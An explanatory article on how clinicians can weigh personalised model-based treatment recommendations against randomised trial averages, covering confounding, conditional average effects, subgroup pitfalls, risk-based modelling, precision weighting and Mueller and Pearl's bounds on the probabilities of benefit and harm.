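# How clinicians should weigh individualised AI recommendations against population-level trial evidence

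## What a trial measures and what a personalised recommendation claims

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in treatment, and then compare the groups' outcomes. A newer kind of evidence is the personalised recommendation, a treatment suggestion that a statistical or AI model produces for one patient from characteristics such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and other illnesses. The recommendation sometimes contradicts the trial result, and the clinician must then decide how much weight to give each.

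Suppose a trial finds that a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 15%. A doctor is about to prescribe it to a patient with the same disease, but a model estimates that the drug would raise this patient's risk of death by 4 percentage points. Whether the two figures contradict each other depends on what each one measures.

### The effect on one patient

Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a patient would have with the drug and Y(0) for the outcome the same patient would have without it. These are the patient's potential outcomes. The individual treatment effect is the difference between them, which Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, write as Y(1,u) − Y(0,u), where u stands for the individual. If death counts as 1 and survival as 0, this difference has three possible values. It is −1 for a patient who would die without the drug and live with it, +1 for a patient who would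 live without it and die with it, and 0 for a patient who would live either way or die either way.

Nobody can observe a drug's effect on an individual patient, which is the difference between the patient's outcome with the drug, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). If the doctor gives the drug, we observe Y(1), and Y(0) becomes the counterfactual, the outcome the patient would have had under the treatment not given. If the doctor withholds the drug, we observe Y(0) and Y(1) is the counterfactual. When the doctor is deciding, both outcomes are unknown. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, who lives another four years on the standard treatment. Nothing that happens to her reveals that a new surgery would have killed her after one year. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).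 More data would not reveal the missing outcome, because it never occurred.

For some conditions, a single patient can take each of the treatments being compared in several alternating periods, in random order. This is called an N-of-1 trial. The comparison still assumes that the patient is comparable from one period to the next, and the design is useless for an outcome like death.

On this account, a rise of 4 percentage points cannot be the effect on any one person, because each patient's two outcomes are assumed to be fixed in advance. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its example of a school trying out a new curriculum, the effect can change from one run of a study to the next because circumstances change. It can even differ between two imagined repeats of the same moment, because the outcome is partly due to chance.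 A patient would then have a distribution of individual effects, with a mean that could well be 4 percentage points. But that mean still depends on unmeasured facts about the patient, and it can have the opposite sign from the average among patients with the same measured characteristics.

### What random assignment makes possible

The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the difference in mean outcome if everyone in a population were treated rather than no one, where E stands for the mean. In the invented case it is −5 percentage points, or five fewer deaths per hundred patients. The trial yields this average without anyone observing the individual differences, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of two means. The treated arm supplies the mean of Y(1) and the untreated arm the mean of Y(0), provided that each arm is a fair sample of the whole population.

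Random assignment makes the arms of a trial fair samples of the same patients. In ordinary practice, treated and untreated patients can differ from the start because doctors have reasons for what they prescribe. Suppose that half the patients in the invented case have mild disease and half have severe disease. Without the drug, 10% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe cases die. With the drug, 7.5% of the mild cases and 22.5% of the severe cases die. A trial that assigns the drug at random will find the death rates given above, 20% without the drug and 15% with it. But suppose doctors outside the trial keep the drug mainly for severe disease, so that 90% of treated patients are severe cases and 90% of untreated patients are mild cases. In these doctors' records, 21% of treated patients and 12% of untreated patients die. The drug seems to add 9 percentage points of risk, although it lowers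 the risk in both mild and severe disease.

This distortion, called confounding, arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example from PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model built on primary care records in New Zealand. The model predicts a five-year risk of 11% for one profile of a woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. This is probably because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the women's risk. The lower figure does not show that stopping the medication would reduce a woman's risk.

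*A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) sets out three conditions for estimating a causal effect from data. Random assignment secures two of them, exchangeability and positivity. Exchangeability means that it would have made no difference which of the two arms got the drug, and positivity means that every patient had some chance of receiving either treatment. The third condition, consistency, requires the recorded outcome to be the patient's potential outcome under the treatment actually assigned, so the treatment must be well defined. If "the drug" covers many doses and starting times, the potential outcome under the drug, Y(1), has no clear meaning. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) cites obesity as the classic ill-defined treatment. Randomisation also protects only the comparison between patients as originally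 assigned. The trial therefore estimates the effect of being assigned the drug, and sorting patients later by whether they kept taking it reintroduces confounding.

An average effect of −5 deaths per hundred patients could come from a drug that saves five in every hundred and harms none, or from one that saves more than five and kills some who would have lived. Trial data can put bounds on the shares of patients saved and killed, but can't identify which patients they are. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) describes a more extreme hypothetical drug, which cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse, but still has a positive average effect.

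### Patients who look alike

The model estimates a quantity between the two described so far, the conditional average treatment effect. This is the average treatment effect among patients who share a given set of measured characteristics, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where X denotes the characteristics and x their values in this patient. An output of "+4 percentage points" is a claim that among a hundred patients with these characteristics, four more would die if all took the drug than if none did.

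Stated like this, the claim is compatible with the trial. If the drug adds 4 points of risk in a group that includes one patient in ten, and removes 6 points in everyone else, the average change in risk is −5 points. But the trial's result does not support the model, because a drug that removes 5 points from every kind of patient would produce the same average.

Words like "individualised" and "personalised" obscure what kind of quantity this is. Hoogland and colleagues use "individualised" in their title, but they note that their quantity "is not truly individual" and describes groups of patients with the same pattern of characteristics. The effect on one patient can differ widely from the average for their group. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, constructs a case in which the effect on each person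 is 1 + x + z, where x is on record and z is not. If z averages −x among people with a given x, the two terms cancel on average. The conditional average effect is then 1 for everybody, while the individual effects vary widely and many are negative. An analyst could estimate the conditional effect perfectly and still have the wrong sign for many people.

The same patient can also have more than one conditional average effect. In another of Vegetabile's constructed examples, a randomised experiment, the average effect is x₁² + 1 among people who share a value of x₁, and 3 − x₂² among people who share a value of x₂. Someone with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 has an expected effect of +1 by the first formula and −1 by the second, and each is correct for its own group. A patient's reference class is the group whose results are used to estimate a probability for that patient, and the characteristics chosen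 determine who is in it.

Each added characteristic narrows the group of comparable patients, and soon no one is left in it. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) assume so many characteristics that each patient's combination is usually unique. No data set has enough exactly matching patients, both on and off the drug, to compare directly, so the analyst fits a model to fill the gaps. A personalised figure therefore draws on patients who differ from the one being treated, and the form of the model determines how much each of them counts.

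### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

An outcome model predicts what will happen to a patient, while an effect model predicts how much a treatment will change that outcome. Hospitals and guidelines widely use outcome models, often called risk scores. Clinicians who treat the patients with the highest scores first may choose patients whom the drug doesn't help, because it may not act on the cause of their high risk of death.

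The reverse mistake is also possible. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022), in *From algorithms to action*, imagine a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict survival in advanced lung cancer, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. A clinician might conclude that these patients will not live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy and withhold it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the clinician would be withholding it from the patients it would help most. The model would still look accurate, because those patients would die early, as predicted.

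A low predicted risk can mislead in a similar way. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model meant to identify hospital patients with pneumonia whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because such patients had often received effective intensive care. The prediction described their risk under current care, and sending them home would have removed the care that kept the risk low. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs predictions of the same patient's risk under each option, such as with and without a drug.

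An effect model estimates a patient's risk with and without the drug. One common method, which Gutman and colleagues describe, fits one model to patients who received the drug and another to those who did not, uses both to predict the new patient's risk, and subtracts one prediction from the other. The difference leaves out the starting risk, which the doctor may want to know, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 40% to 44% are both 4 percentage points. Any confounding in the data used to fit the models also carries over into the difference, which matters a good deal if the data came from doctors who reserved the drug for severe disease.

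A patient's benefit still depends on their untreated risk. If the drug cuts every patient's risk by a quarter, as a fall from 20% to 15% would suggest, a patient with an untreated risk of 40% gains 10 percentage points and a patient at 4% gains one. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) calls the absolute difference in risk the most relevant scale for clinical decisions and describes how analysts can sort a trial's patients by predicted risk to see how that difference varies. If the proportional cut is the same for everyone, differences in untreated risk can change the size of the benefit but can't turn it into harm.

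A model that gives +4 for one patient and −5 on average implies that the drug works differently in different kinds of patient. The characteristics behind such a difference are called treatment effect modifiers. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* distinguishes them from merely prognostic factors, which help predict how the patient will do. The doctor can therefore ask of the hypothetical recommendation which characteristic of this patient reverses the drug's effect, and what evidence there is that it does.

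### Three meanings of "cannot be checked"

The doctor might object that the model's figure cannot be checked. The objection has three quite different meanings.

It may mean that nobody will ever see what the drug did to this patient compared with what would have happened otherwise. That is true of every treatment, including those supported by the best trials.

Perhaps nobody has yet tested the model's advice on a group of patients. Researchers could do so by randomising patients for whom the model advises against the drug and counting the deaths in each arm, or by looking for such patients in the records of the finished trial. A good result would show that the advice is right on average for patients like these, but it would not show how the drug affects each of them.

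Or it may mean that no comparable group has been studied at all. Perhaps the trial excluded patients with kidney failure, this patient has kidney failure, and no hospital has records of such patients taking the drug. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, suggests that good data on statins might be missing for young and otherwise healthy people with high blood lipids. A comparable group has to be similar to the patient in whatever alters the drug's effect, since no group is identical to any patient. For a new drug or a rare disease, nobody may know what those factors are. Applying the trial's average to this patient is then as much an extrapolation as using the model's figure.

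### The doctor's four options

Given the trial's −5 and the model's +4, the doctor can follow the trial and prescribe, overriding the model's recommendation. To justify the override, the doctor would need a reason to think that the trial's average applies to this patient or that the model's prediction of a reversed effect is unsound.

Following the model means withholding a drug that saves lives on average, so the doctor needs a reason to believe the conditional estimate. That depends on where its data came from, whether confounding could explain it, whether it has held up in patients whose data weren't used to produce it, and how uncertain it is. Gutman and colleagues would let a system return no recommendation for a patient when the range of plausible effects includes both benefit and harm, as with an estimate of +4 and a range from −3 to +11.

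The third option is to gather more information, for example by ordering another blood test, asking a specialist or checking how the model reached its figure. This makes sense if the information could change the choice and the patient can safely wait.

Finally, the doctor can put the choice to the patient. Treatments affect more than survival, so Weisenthal describes the decision as a search for the option with the highest expected utility. This means listing the possible results of each option, including side effects, weighting each result by its probability given the patient's characteristics, and valuing it as this patient would. The probabilities have to come from evidence, but the values differ from person to person, and van Amsterdam and colleagues note that two patients with the same predicted outcomes may reasonably choose differently. This is a strong reason to ask the patient when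 the options trade longer life against discomfort, but a weaker one when the disagreement is about whether the drug raises or lowers the risk of death, because the patient can't settle that any better than the doctor can.

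## What a trial average says about one patient

One argument for always following the model over the trial when the two disagree is that the average patient does not exist, so a prediction made for a real patient should prevail over an average. Critics of evidence-based medicine, the practice of choosing treatments based on the best available research, especially randomised trials, share this distrust of averages. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (Shahn and Stensrud, 2026) quotes a forceful version from the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. In 2018, they described a physician who endorses evidence-based medicine and tells you that a drug will work for you because a trial has shown that "it works". They advised you to "find a physician who knows that you and the average are not the same".

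That is a warning against a promise no trial can support. It leaves open whether a statistical model would do any better. To get from the remark to the conclusion that the model should prevail, the argument needs four premises:

1. A trial reports an average, and no real patient is the average patient.
2. A drug's effect varies from patient to patient, so the average is a poor guide for any one of them.
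3. The model's prediction is about this patient.
4. A prediction about this patient should outweigh a result about a group.

### No patient is average

A trial average misleads only to the extent that the treatment's effect differs between patients. The fact that no patient is average does not by itself make the figure wrong. If a drug lowered everyone's blood pressure by 10 points, the average effect would be 10 points, and that figure would be right for every patient, however unusual.

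The physician in Deaton and Cartwright's remark makes a separate mistake by taking "it works" to mean "it will work for you". In the hypothetical trial where the drug cut deaths from 20% to 15%, 80 of every 100 patients would have survived without the drug, so it could not have saved them.

A better reason for doubt is that the patients in a trial may differ from the patient being treated. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) point out that entry criteria keep some people out of a trial but do not make those admitted typical of anyone. Their example is TARGET, a study of the painkiller lumiracoxib in osteoarthritis. Some centres compared it with naproxen and others with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts of the study still differed at the start, and outcomes differed even among those who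 took lumiracoxib. A doctor should therefore be wary of applying the death rates in a trial's arms, such as 20% and 15%, to a new patient. Dawid and Senn think it may still be reasonable to apply the difference between the arms, or at least its direction, because random assignment protects that comparison.

The average is also the right figure to use when the doctor lacks the information that would improve on it. Suppose the drug harms the one patient in ten who carries a certain gene, and no test for the gene is available. The doctor can't tell whether this patient is a carrier, and weighting the harm and the benefit by their probabilities gives the trial's average.

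### Benefit depends on the patient's risk

The second premise, that a drug's effect varies between patients, is nearly always true of absolute benefit, which shrinks as the patient's untreated risk falls. The risk of side effects often does not. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter (a relative risk of 0.75) but causes a major bleed in 2 of every 100 patients, whatever their starting risk, and that patients dread the bleed as much as the heart attack.

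| Risk of heart attack without the drug | Risk with the drug | Heart attacks prevented per 100 patients | Gain after subtracting 2 bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 1 | −1 |
| 8% | 6% | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 | +3 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | +8 |

A trial in patients with an average risk of 20% would find a net gain of 3 per hundred. But anyone whose risk is below 8% would do better without the drug.

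The PATH statement, by Kent and colleagues, recommends risk modelling to find this pattern in trials that have shown an overall benefit. Analysts use a model to predict each patient's risk of the outcome from many characteristics at once, group the patients by predicted risk, and compare treated with untreated patients within each group. Sorting by one characteristic at a time, such as age or sex, usually fails to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, which applies the method to a large stroke trial, notes that risk factors tend to cluster in the same people.

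Kent and colleagues illustrate the method with RITA-3, a trial of 1,810 patients with unstable angina or a related kind of heart attack. The trial compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach and counted deaths and non-fatal heart attacks over five years. The one-eighth of patients with the highest predicted risk had about eight times as many of these events as the lowest-risk quarter, and they benefited greatly from early invasive treatment. The lower-risk half did not benefit. The trial's average was close to the result in only one of the four risk groups, the second highest. Kent and colleagues suggest that the procedure may carry a small risk that is the same for everyone, which would cancel the benefit for patients who had little to gain.

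The PATH statement recommends that analysts planning to model risk write their plan before they look at the trial data, and preferably use a good risk model developed elsewhere. If they have to build their own, they should fit it to both arms of the trial together. A model fitted only to untreated patients partly fits chance outcomes among them, so its high-risk group contains too many people who happened to die untreated. This makes the drug look better than it is for high-risk patients and worse than it is for low-risk patients. Analysts should report the outcome rates, the relative and absolute effects and any serious harms for each risk group. Before clinicians use the results, someone should also check the risk model's predictions against outcomes in the kind of patients they treat.

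Researchers have extended the method to ordinary patient records, where they also have to adjust for confounding. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compares two kinds of blood pressure drug, thiazide diuretics and ACE inhibitors, in three databases. For patients at low risk of a heart attack, the choice between them made a negligible absolute difference to all three outcomes that the drugs are meant to prevent.

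A doctor can make a rough version of the same calculation for one patient. In Weisenthal's example of statins, which lower cholesterol, the doctor takes the treatment effect from a trial, estimates the patient's risk without the drug, and prescribes it if it works and the risk is high. Guidelines simplify this further by recommending a statin above a fixed risk, such as 10%. According to Weisenthal, these shortcuts leave out side effects and the patient's preferences, and they go wrong if statins work better at some ages than at others. Weisenthal adds that the usual risk calculator is open to confounding because it is based on observational data.

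A trial's average result is a poor guide to how much one patient will gain, but the trial's own data can provide much of the correction. However, differences in risk are unlikely to explain the model's prediction of 4 extra deaths per hundred patients like this one, because the drug would also have to cause at least 4 deaths per hundred in some other way.

### The group behind a personalised prediction

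The model's prediction is a conditional average treatment effect, an average over a group of similar patients, which conflicts with the third premise that the prediction is about this patient. The doctor is comparing a large group defined by the trial's entry criteria with a smaller one defined by the model's inputs. Kent and colleagues accordingly describe the goal of personalising evidence as finding the best way to group patients.

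Any patient belongs to many groups, and the results in those groups differ, which is known as the reference class problem. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer people, so the estimate becomes less certain. Suppose the invented trial had 10,000 patients, half in each arm. The standard error of its 5-point benefit, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the result, would be about 0.8 points. If half of them share a yes-or-no characteristic with this patient and the doctor counts only that half, 5,000 remain and the standard error rises to 1.1 points. Each further such characteristic halves the group again and multiplies the standard error by about 1.4. After six characteristics in total, only 156 patients are left and the standard error is 6.1 points, larger than the benefit being estimated.

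A model that uses data from people who only partly match the patient might assume, for example, that age changes the drug's effect by the same amount in people with and without diabetes. This makes the standard error smaller, but if the assumption is wrong, the prediction is biased, and the standard error does not reflect that bias.

A patient's estimated risk depends on the group chosen for comparison, and more data would not remove that choice. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews evidence that valid methods can give the same person very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population. Suppose 20% of patients with some disease die. One model uses only age, and gives a risk of 30% to the older half and 10% to the younger half. Another uses only a kidney test, and gives 35%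 to the half with poor results and 5% to the half with good ones. Both can be accurate in the sense that 30% of the patients given a risk of 30% die, and likewise for the other figures. An older patient with good kidney results has a risk of 30% under the first model and 5% under the second. A third model that used both age and the kidney test might give 8%, and adding a genetic test could change the figure again.

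The paper concludes that a patient may have no single "true" risk for the models to find. If that is right, a doctor defending a personalised recommendation has to argue that the model groups patients by the factors that change the drug's effect, and that its estimate for the group is reliable. The doctor can't defend the recommendation by calling that estimate the patient's own risk.

### False subgroups and chance responders

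The fourth premise, that clinicians should prefer the more specific figure, is strong in principle. Dawid and Senn, who reject the use of counterfactuals in choosing treatments, set out the standard decision-theory rule, which is to treat a patient if the average treatment effect, conditional on everything known about that patient, is beneficial. Applied to many patients, this rule produces more recoveries than any other rule that uses the same information. But the proof assumes that the conditional effects are known almost perfectly. In practice they are estimates, and even a specific estimate can be badly wrong.

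The best-known warning against trusting subgroup results comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988. Overall, aspirin cut deaths from vascular causes by nearly a quarter. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to slightly harm those born under Gemini or Libra and greatly help everyone else.

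No one proposed withholding aspirin from patients born under Gemini, because no one believes that star signs affect the heart. A difference between subgroups defined by kidney function or a genetic marker can also arise by chance, and it will look much more convincing. If analysts run independent tests on 17 characteristics that don't change a drug's effect, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 58%. Trials are also poor at detecting real differences between subgroups. When analysts split a trial into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall benefit therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting the benefit itself.

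Senn has argued for many years that apparent "responders" to a drug are often a product of chance variation, though some clinicians would say they see individual differences for themselves. Suppose 70% of patients in a headache trial get relief from a pill. The pill might always work in 70% of people and never in the rest, in which case a test that identified the responders would be valuable. It might instead work in everyone on 70% of occasions, which would leave nothing for a test to find. A trial that treats each patient once can't distinguish between these possibilities.

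If 70% of patients in a trial get relief from a headache treatment, it may work every time for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it may work 70% of the time for every patient. Treating everyone for a second headache would help distinguish these cases. In the first case, 70% of patients would get relief both times and 30% neither time. In the second, if the occasions are independent, 49% would get relief both times, 42% once and 9% not at all. Statisticians call this separating the components of variance, which are the variation between patients, the variation within one patient from occasion to occasion, and the part of the treatment's effect that differs consistently from one patient to another. Only the last component gives a reason to treat patients differently.

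Dawid and Senn describe a study by Shumaker and Metzler that made this separation. It was a bioequivalence study, which tests whether two formulations of a drug deliver the same amount into the blood. In such studies, each volunteer normally takes both formulations on separate days, in random order, and researchers calculate the ratio between the amounts absorbed. Here the volunteers repeated the comparison, which made it possible to check whether anyone's ratio was consistently unusual. There was no evidence that it was. Dawid and Senn conclude that the average over all the volunteers was a better estimate of any one person's ratio than that person's own measurements.

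This result counts against a strong form of the premise, because a person's own measurements are more personal than anything a model could infer from other people. However, Dawid and Senn call bioequivalence an extreme example. There is little reason to expect individual differences between two formulations of one drug, but very good reason to expect them with a cancer drug that acts on a particular mutation.

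### What an effect model has to show

Kent and colleagues call the more ambitious approach effect modelling. The contrast with risk modelling is easiest to see in the equations. Let t be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, let r be a score that summarises a patient's predicted risk, and let f be a function that turns a total into a probability. A risk model can then take the form

risk = f(α + βt + γr + δrt)

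The single term δrt allows the treatment's relative effect to change with risk. An effect model replaces r with separate characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on, each with its own treatment interaction term, such as δ₁x₁t and δ₂x₂t. It can therefore detect when a drug harms patients with a particular combination of characteristics. However, the extra terms also make it more likely to fit random variation, and Kent and colleagues warn that such models can show benefit and harm from a treatment that does nothing.

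The PATH statement therefore asks more of effect models:

- An effect modifier that the evidence makes highly credible belongs in the model. A low p-value is not enough to make it credible.
- Analysts should avoid picking modifiers by testing characteristics one at a time.
- They should use methods that take account of the model's complexity, such as penalisation, which shrinks the estimated terms towards zero.
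- They should not judge the model only by how well it predicts outcomes.

Kent and colleagues also mention a safer procedure, in which analysts define the groups in one data set and estimate the effects in another. They expect highly credible effect modifiers to be rare in trials of ordinary size.

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the PATH statement and used models to look for differences in treatment effect between patients. Of the 41 effect-modelling analyses, only 7 kept to a few characteristics with strong prior evidence, and the median number tested was 17. Analysts checked their predictions on outside data in 10 of the 41. Twelve of the analyses came from trials with no overall effect, and in 11 of those the analysts claimed to have found patients whom the treatment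 affected differently. The reviewers considered 3 of the 11 claims credible.

Overall, 87% of risk models met the reviewers' criteria for credibility, against 32% of effect models. The gap is partly due to the criteria, which favour testing few modifiers and having prior evidence for them. Selby and colleagues say they expected risk models to do well on such a test, and Kent co-wrote the review. An effect model could usually earn a moderate rating by predicting effects correctly in patients outside the data used to build it, which is more useful for a doctor to know. More than a third of the reports contained a credible difference large enough to change treatment, so dismissing all such findings would be wrong.

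### Weighing the average against the prediction

If neither figure wins automatically, the doctor has to combine them. One method is precision-weighted averaging, which gives more weight to the more certain figure. Count benefit as positive, so that the trial's result is +5 points and the model's prediction is −4. Suppose that the true effects in the kinds of patient the model distinguishes follow a bell curve around +5, with a standard deviation of τ points, and that the model's prediction has a standard error of s points. The best estimate for this patient's group is then

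combined benefit = (5/τ² − 4/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

Let τ be 3, and suppose the trial average is a 5-point benefit while the model predicts a 4-point harm. If the model's standard error is 6, the trial average gets a weight of 1/9 and the prediction 1/36, or 80% and 20% of the total. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 4, a benefit of 3.2 points, so the doctor should prescribe. If the standard error is 2, the prediction gets 69% of the weight and the combined estimate is a harm of about 1.2 points. The estimate changes from benefit to harm, and the decision changes with it, when the standard error falls below about 2.7.

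These estimates are uncertain. Under the same assumptions, there is still about a 12% chance that the drug harms this group on average when the standard error is 6, and about a 23% chance that it helps when the standard error is 2. The flip at 2.7 also assumes that only deaths matter. If the drug has unpleasant side effects, a patient may reasonably want more than a tiny benefit before taking it.

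The calculation assumes that the spread of true effects is known, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Spread of true effects (τ) | Combined estimate, model standard error 6 | Combined estimate, model standard error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | benefit of 4.8 | benefit of 3.2 |
| 3 points | benefit of 3.2 | harm of 1.2 |
| 6 points | benefit of 0.5 | harm of 3.1 |

The more someone thinks patients differ in their response to a drug, the wider the spread they will choose and the more they will follow the model over the trial. The bioequivalence study is the limiting case, in which the spread is nearly zero and the average gets all the weight. Trials rarely show which spread is right, because they measure differences between groups poorly. The formula treats the trial's average as exact and as applicable to patients like this one. If the average is uncertain, its squared standard error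 should be added to τ², which shifts some weight to the model.

The model must also be unbiased. A standard error measures chance error, but not confounding or wrong assumptions about how characteristics combine. Suppose the model with a standard error of 2 was built from hospital records, and the doctor thinks confounding could easily have moved its prediction by 3 points in either direction. Treating those 3 points as a further standard deviation gives a total uncertainty of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. The combined estimate then becomes a benefit again, of about 1.3 points.

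A large disagreement is a reason to check these assumptions. With a spread of 3 points, a true effect of −4 is three standard deviations from the average, and only about one in 740 kinds of patient would have an effect that bad. An imprecise model will often produce such a figure by chance, but when a precise model does, the doctor should suspect that the spread is wider than assumed or that the model is biased.

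Finally, the developers must not have built the model from the trial's data. Otherwise, any luck in the trial's result is also in the prediction, and the formula counts the same evidence twice. If the model is penalised, penalisation has usually pulled its prediction some way towards the average already, and applying the formula would discount it a second time. The doctor therefore needs to know how the developers produced the −4 before deciding how much to trust it.

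## Counterfactual reasoning about an individual patient

A trial's average and a model's prediction are both net effects, so neither shows how many patients a drug saves and how many it kills. Some researchers argue that doctors should consider these two numbers when deciding whether to prescribe the drug, and that combining a trial with ordinary patient records can often reveal them. Others reply that more patients will die if doctors act on these numbers.

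### Same trial result, different drugs

Mueller and Pearl begin with a placebo-controlled trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm, so the drug's average effect is zero. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, while the remaining 80% survive either way. The trial result would be the same in both cases, however many patients took part.

Suppose the drug also relieves pain temporarily. If it has no effect on survival, anyone in pain has a good reason to take it. If it saves some patients and kills others, Mueller and Pearl expect the risk to scare away people with mild pain, but expect people in unbearable pain to accept it, hoping to be among those the drug saves.

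Clinicians can tell the two drugs apart using usual-care data, which are records of patients who chose with their doctors whether to take the drug. If everyone in the records survived, whether or not they took the drug, it can't be the drug that does nothing, because 10% of patients would then have died whatever they chose. Since each patient survived with the option they chose, none would have died both with and without the drug. The 10% who died in the trial's drug arm would therefore have lived without the drug, and the 10% who died on placebo would have lived with it.

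Less extreme records can also show that the drug affects some patients. If the drug does nothing, 90% of patients survive regardless of who takes it, so any other survival rate under usual care means that the drug affects somebody. A rate of exactly 90% would be inconclusive, because patients may choose without any idea of how they will respond.

Mueller and Pearl also describe records with the opposite pattern, in which everyone who took the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived. The drug neither saves nor kills anyone, although these records make it look lethal. A patient saved by the drug would live if they took it and die if they didn't, but the records contain nobody who took it and lived or avoided it and died. The drug therefore saves no one, and since its average effect is zero, it kills no one either. The patients who took it must be exactly the 10% who would have died anyway.

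In all these cases the records are useful because of confounding, which an analyst estimating the average effect would have to remove. Patients' choices carry information about hidden facts that also affect how they respond to treatment. The answer matters for research because if a drug with no average effect saves many patients, investigators have a reason to look for the characteristics that identify them, as *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* points out.

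### Bounds on benefit and harm

Mueller and Pearl's main example is a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it, with nearly the same figures for men and women. In a survey of usual care, 70% of each sex take the drug. Men who take it recover as often as men who avoid it, but women who take it recover much less often than women who avoid it, perhaps because many of the women who take it are already in an advanced stage of the disease.

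| Patients who recovered | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, with the drug | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 489 of 1,000 (49%) |
| Trial, without the drug | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |
| Usual care, took the drug | 980 of 1,400 (70%) | 378 of 1,400 (27%) |
| Usual care, avoided the drug | 420 of 600 (70%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |

The probability of benefit is the chance that a patient recovers only if treated, and the probability of harm is the chance that a patient recovers only if untreated. Benefit minus harm always equals the average effect, because patients who would have the same outcome either way add nothing to it. The trial alone leaves a wide range of possible values for each. Among men, the drug might benefit 28% and harm nobody, or benefit 49% and harm 21%.

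In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the narrowest limits that trial and usual-care data together can place on the probability of benefit. Let T be the recovery rate if everyone takes the drug, C the rate if nobody does, and U the rate under usual care. The probability of benefit is at least the largest lower limit in this table and at most the smallest upper limit.

| Limit on the probability of benefit | Men | Women |
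|---|---|---|
| Lower: zero | 0% | 0% |
| Lower: T − C | 28% | 27.9% |
| Lower: U − C | 49% | 18.9% |
| Lower: T − U | −21% | 9% |
| Upper: T | 49% | 48.9% |
| Upper: 1 − C | 79% | 79% |
| Upper: share who took the drug and recovered + share who avoided it and died | 58% | 27.9% |
| Upper: T − C + share who took the drug and died + share who avoided it and recovered | 70% | 100% |

For men, the tightest lower and upper limits on the probability of benefit are both 49%, so the probability is exactly 49%. Under usual care 70% of men recover, but only 21% would recover if nobody took the drug. The extra 49 men in every hundred must have taken the drug and would have died without it. The share who benefit can't be above 49%, because only 49% recover when everyone takes the drug. Subtracting the average effect of 28 points from the probability of benefit gives a 21% probability of harm.

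For women, the lower and upper limits on the probability of benefit are both 27.9%. A woman who benefits would recover with the drug and die without it, so under usual care she either took it and recovered (18.9% of women) or avoided it and died (9%). The total equals the trial's average effect, which is the share of women who benefit minus the share who are harmed, so the drug harms no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has to weigh a 49% chance that it will save him against a 21% chance that it will kill him. If researchers found a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, and doctors gave the drug only to the other men, 70% of all men would recover.

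The result also affects the "number needed to treat", a common measure of how many patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Analysts usually calculate it as 1 divided by the average effect, which for these men gives about 3.6. Mueller and Pearl argue that "prevent" refers to patients whom the drug saves, so the divisor should be the probability of benefit, which gives about 2. A doctor planning for a whole group would still want the usual figure, which is the number of men who must be treated for one additional recovery after subtracting those whom the drug kills.

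These calculations need no model of why patients chose as they did, but they assume that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people and that each patient responds to the drug in the same way in both settings. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely assume this, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations that can change how patients respond, and because trials recruit by strict health criteria.

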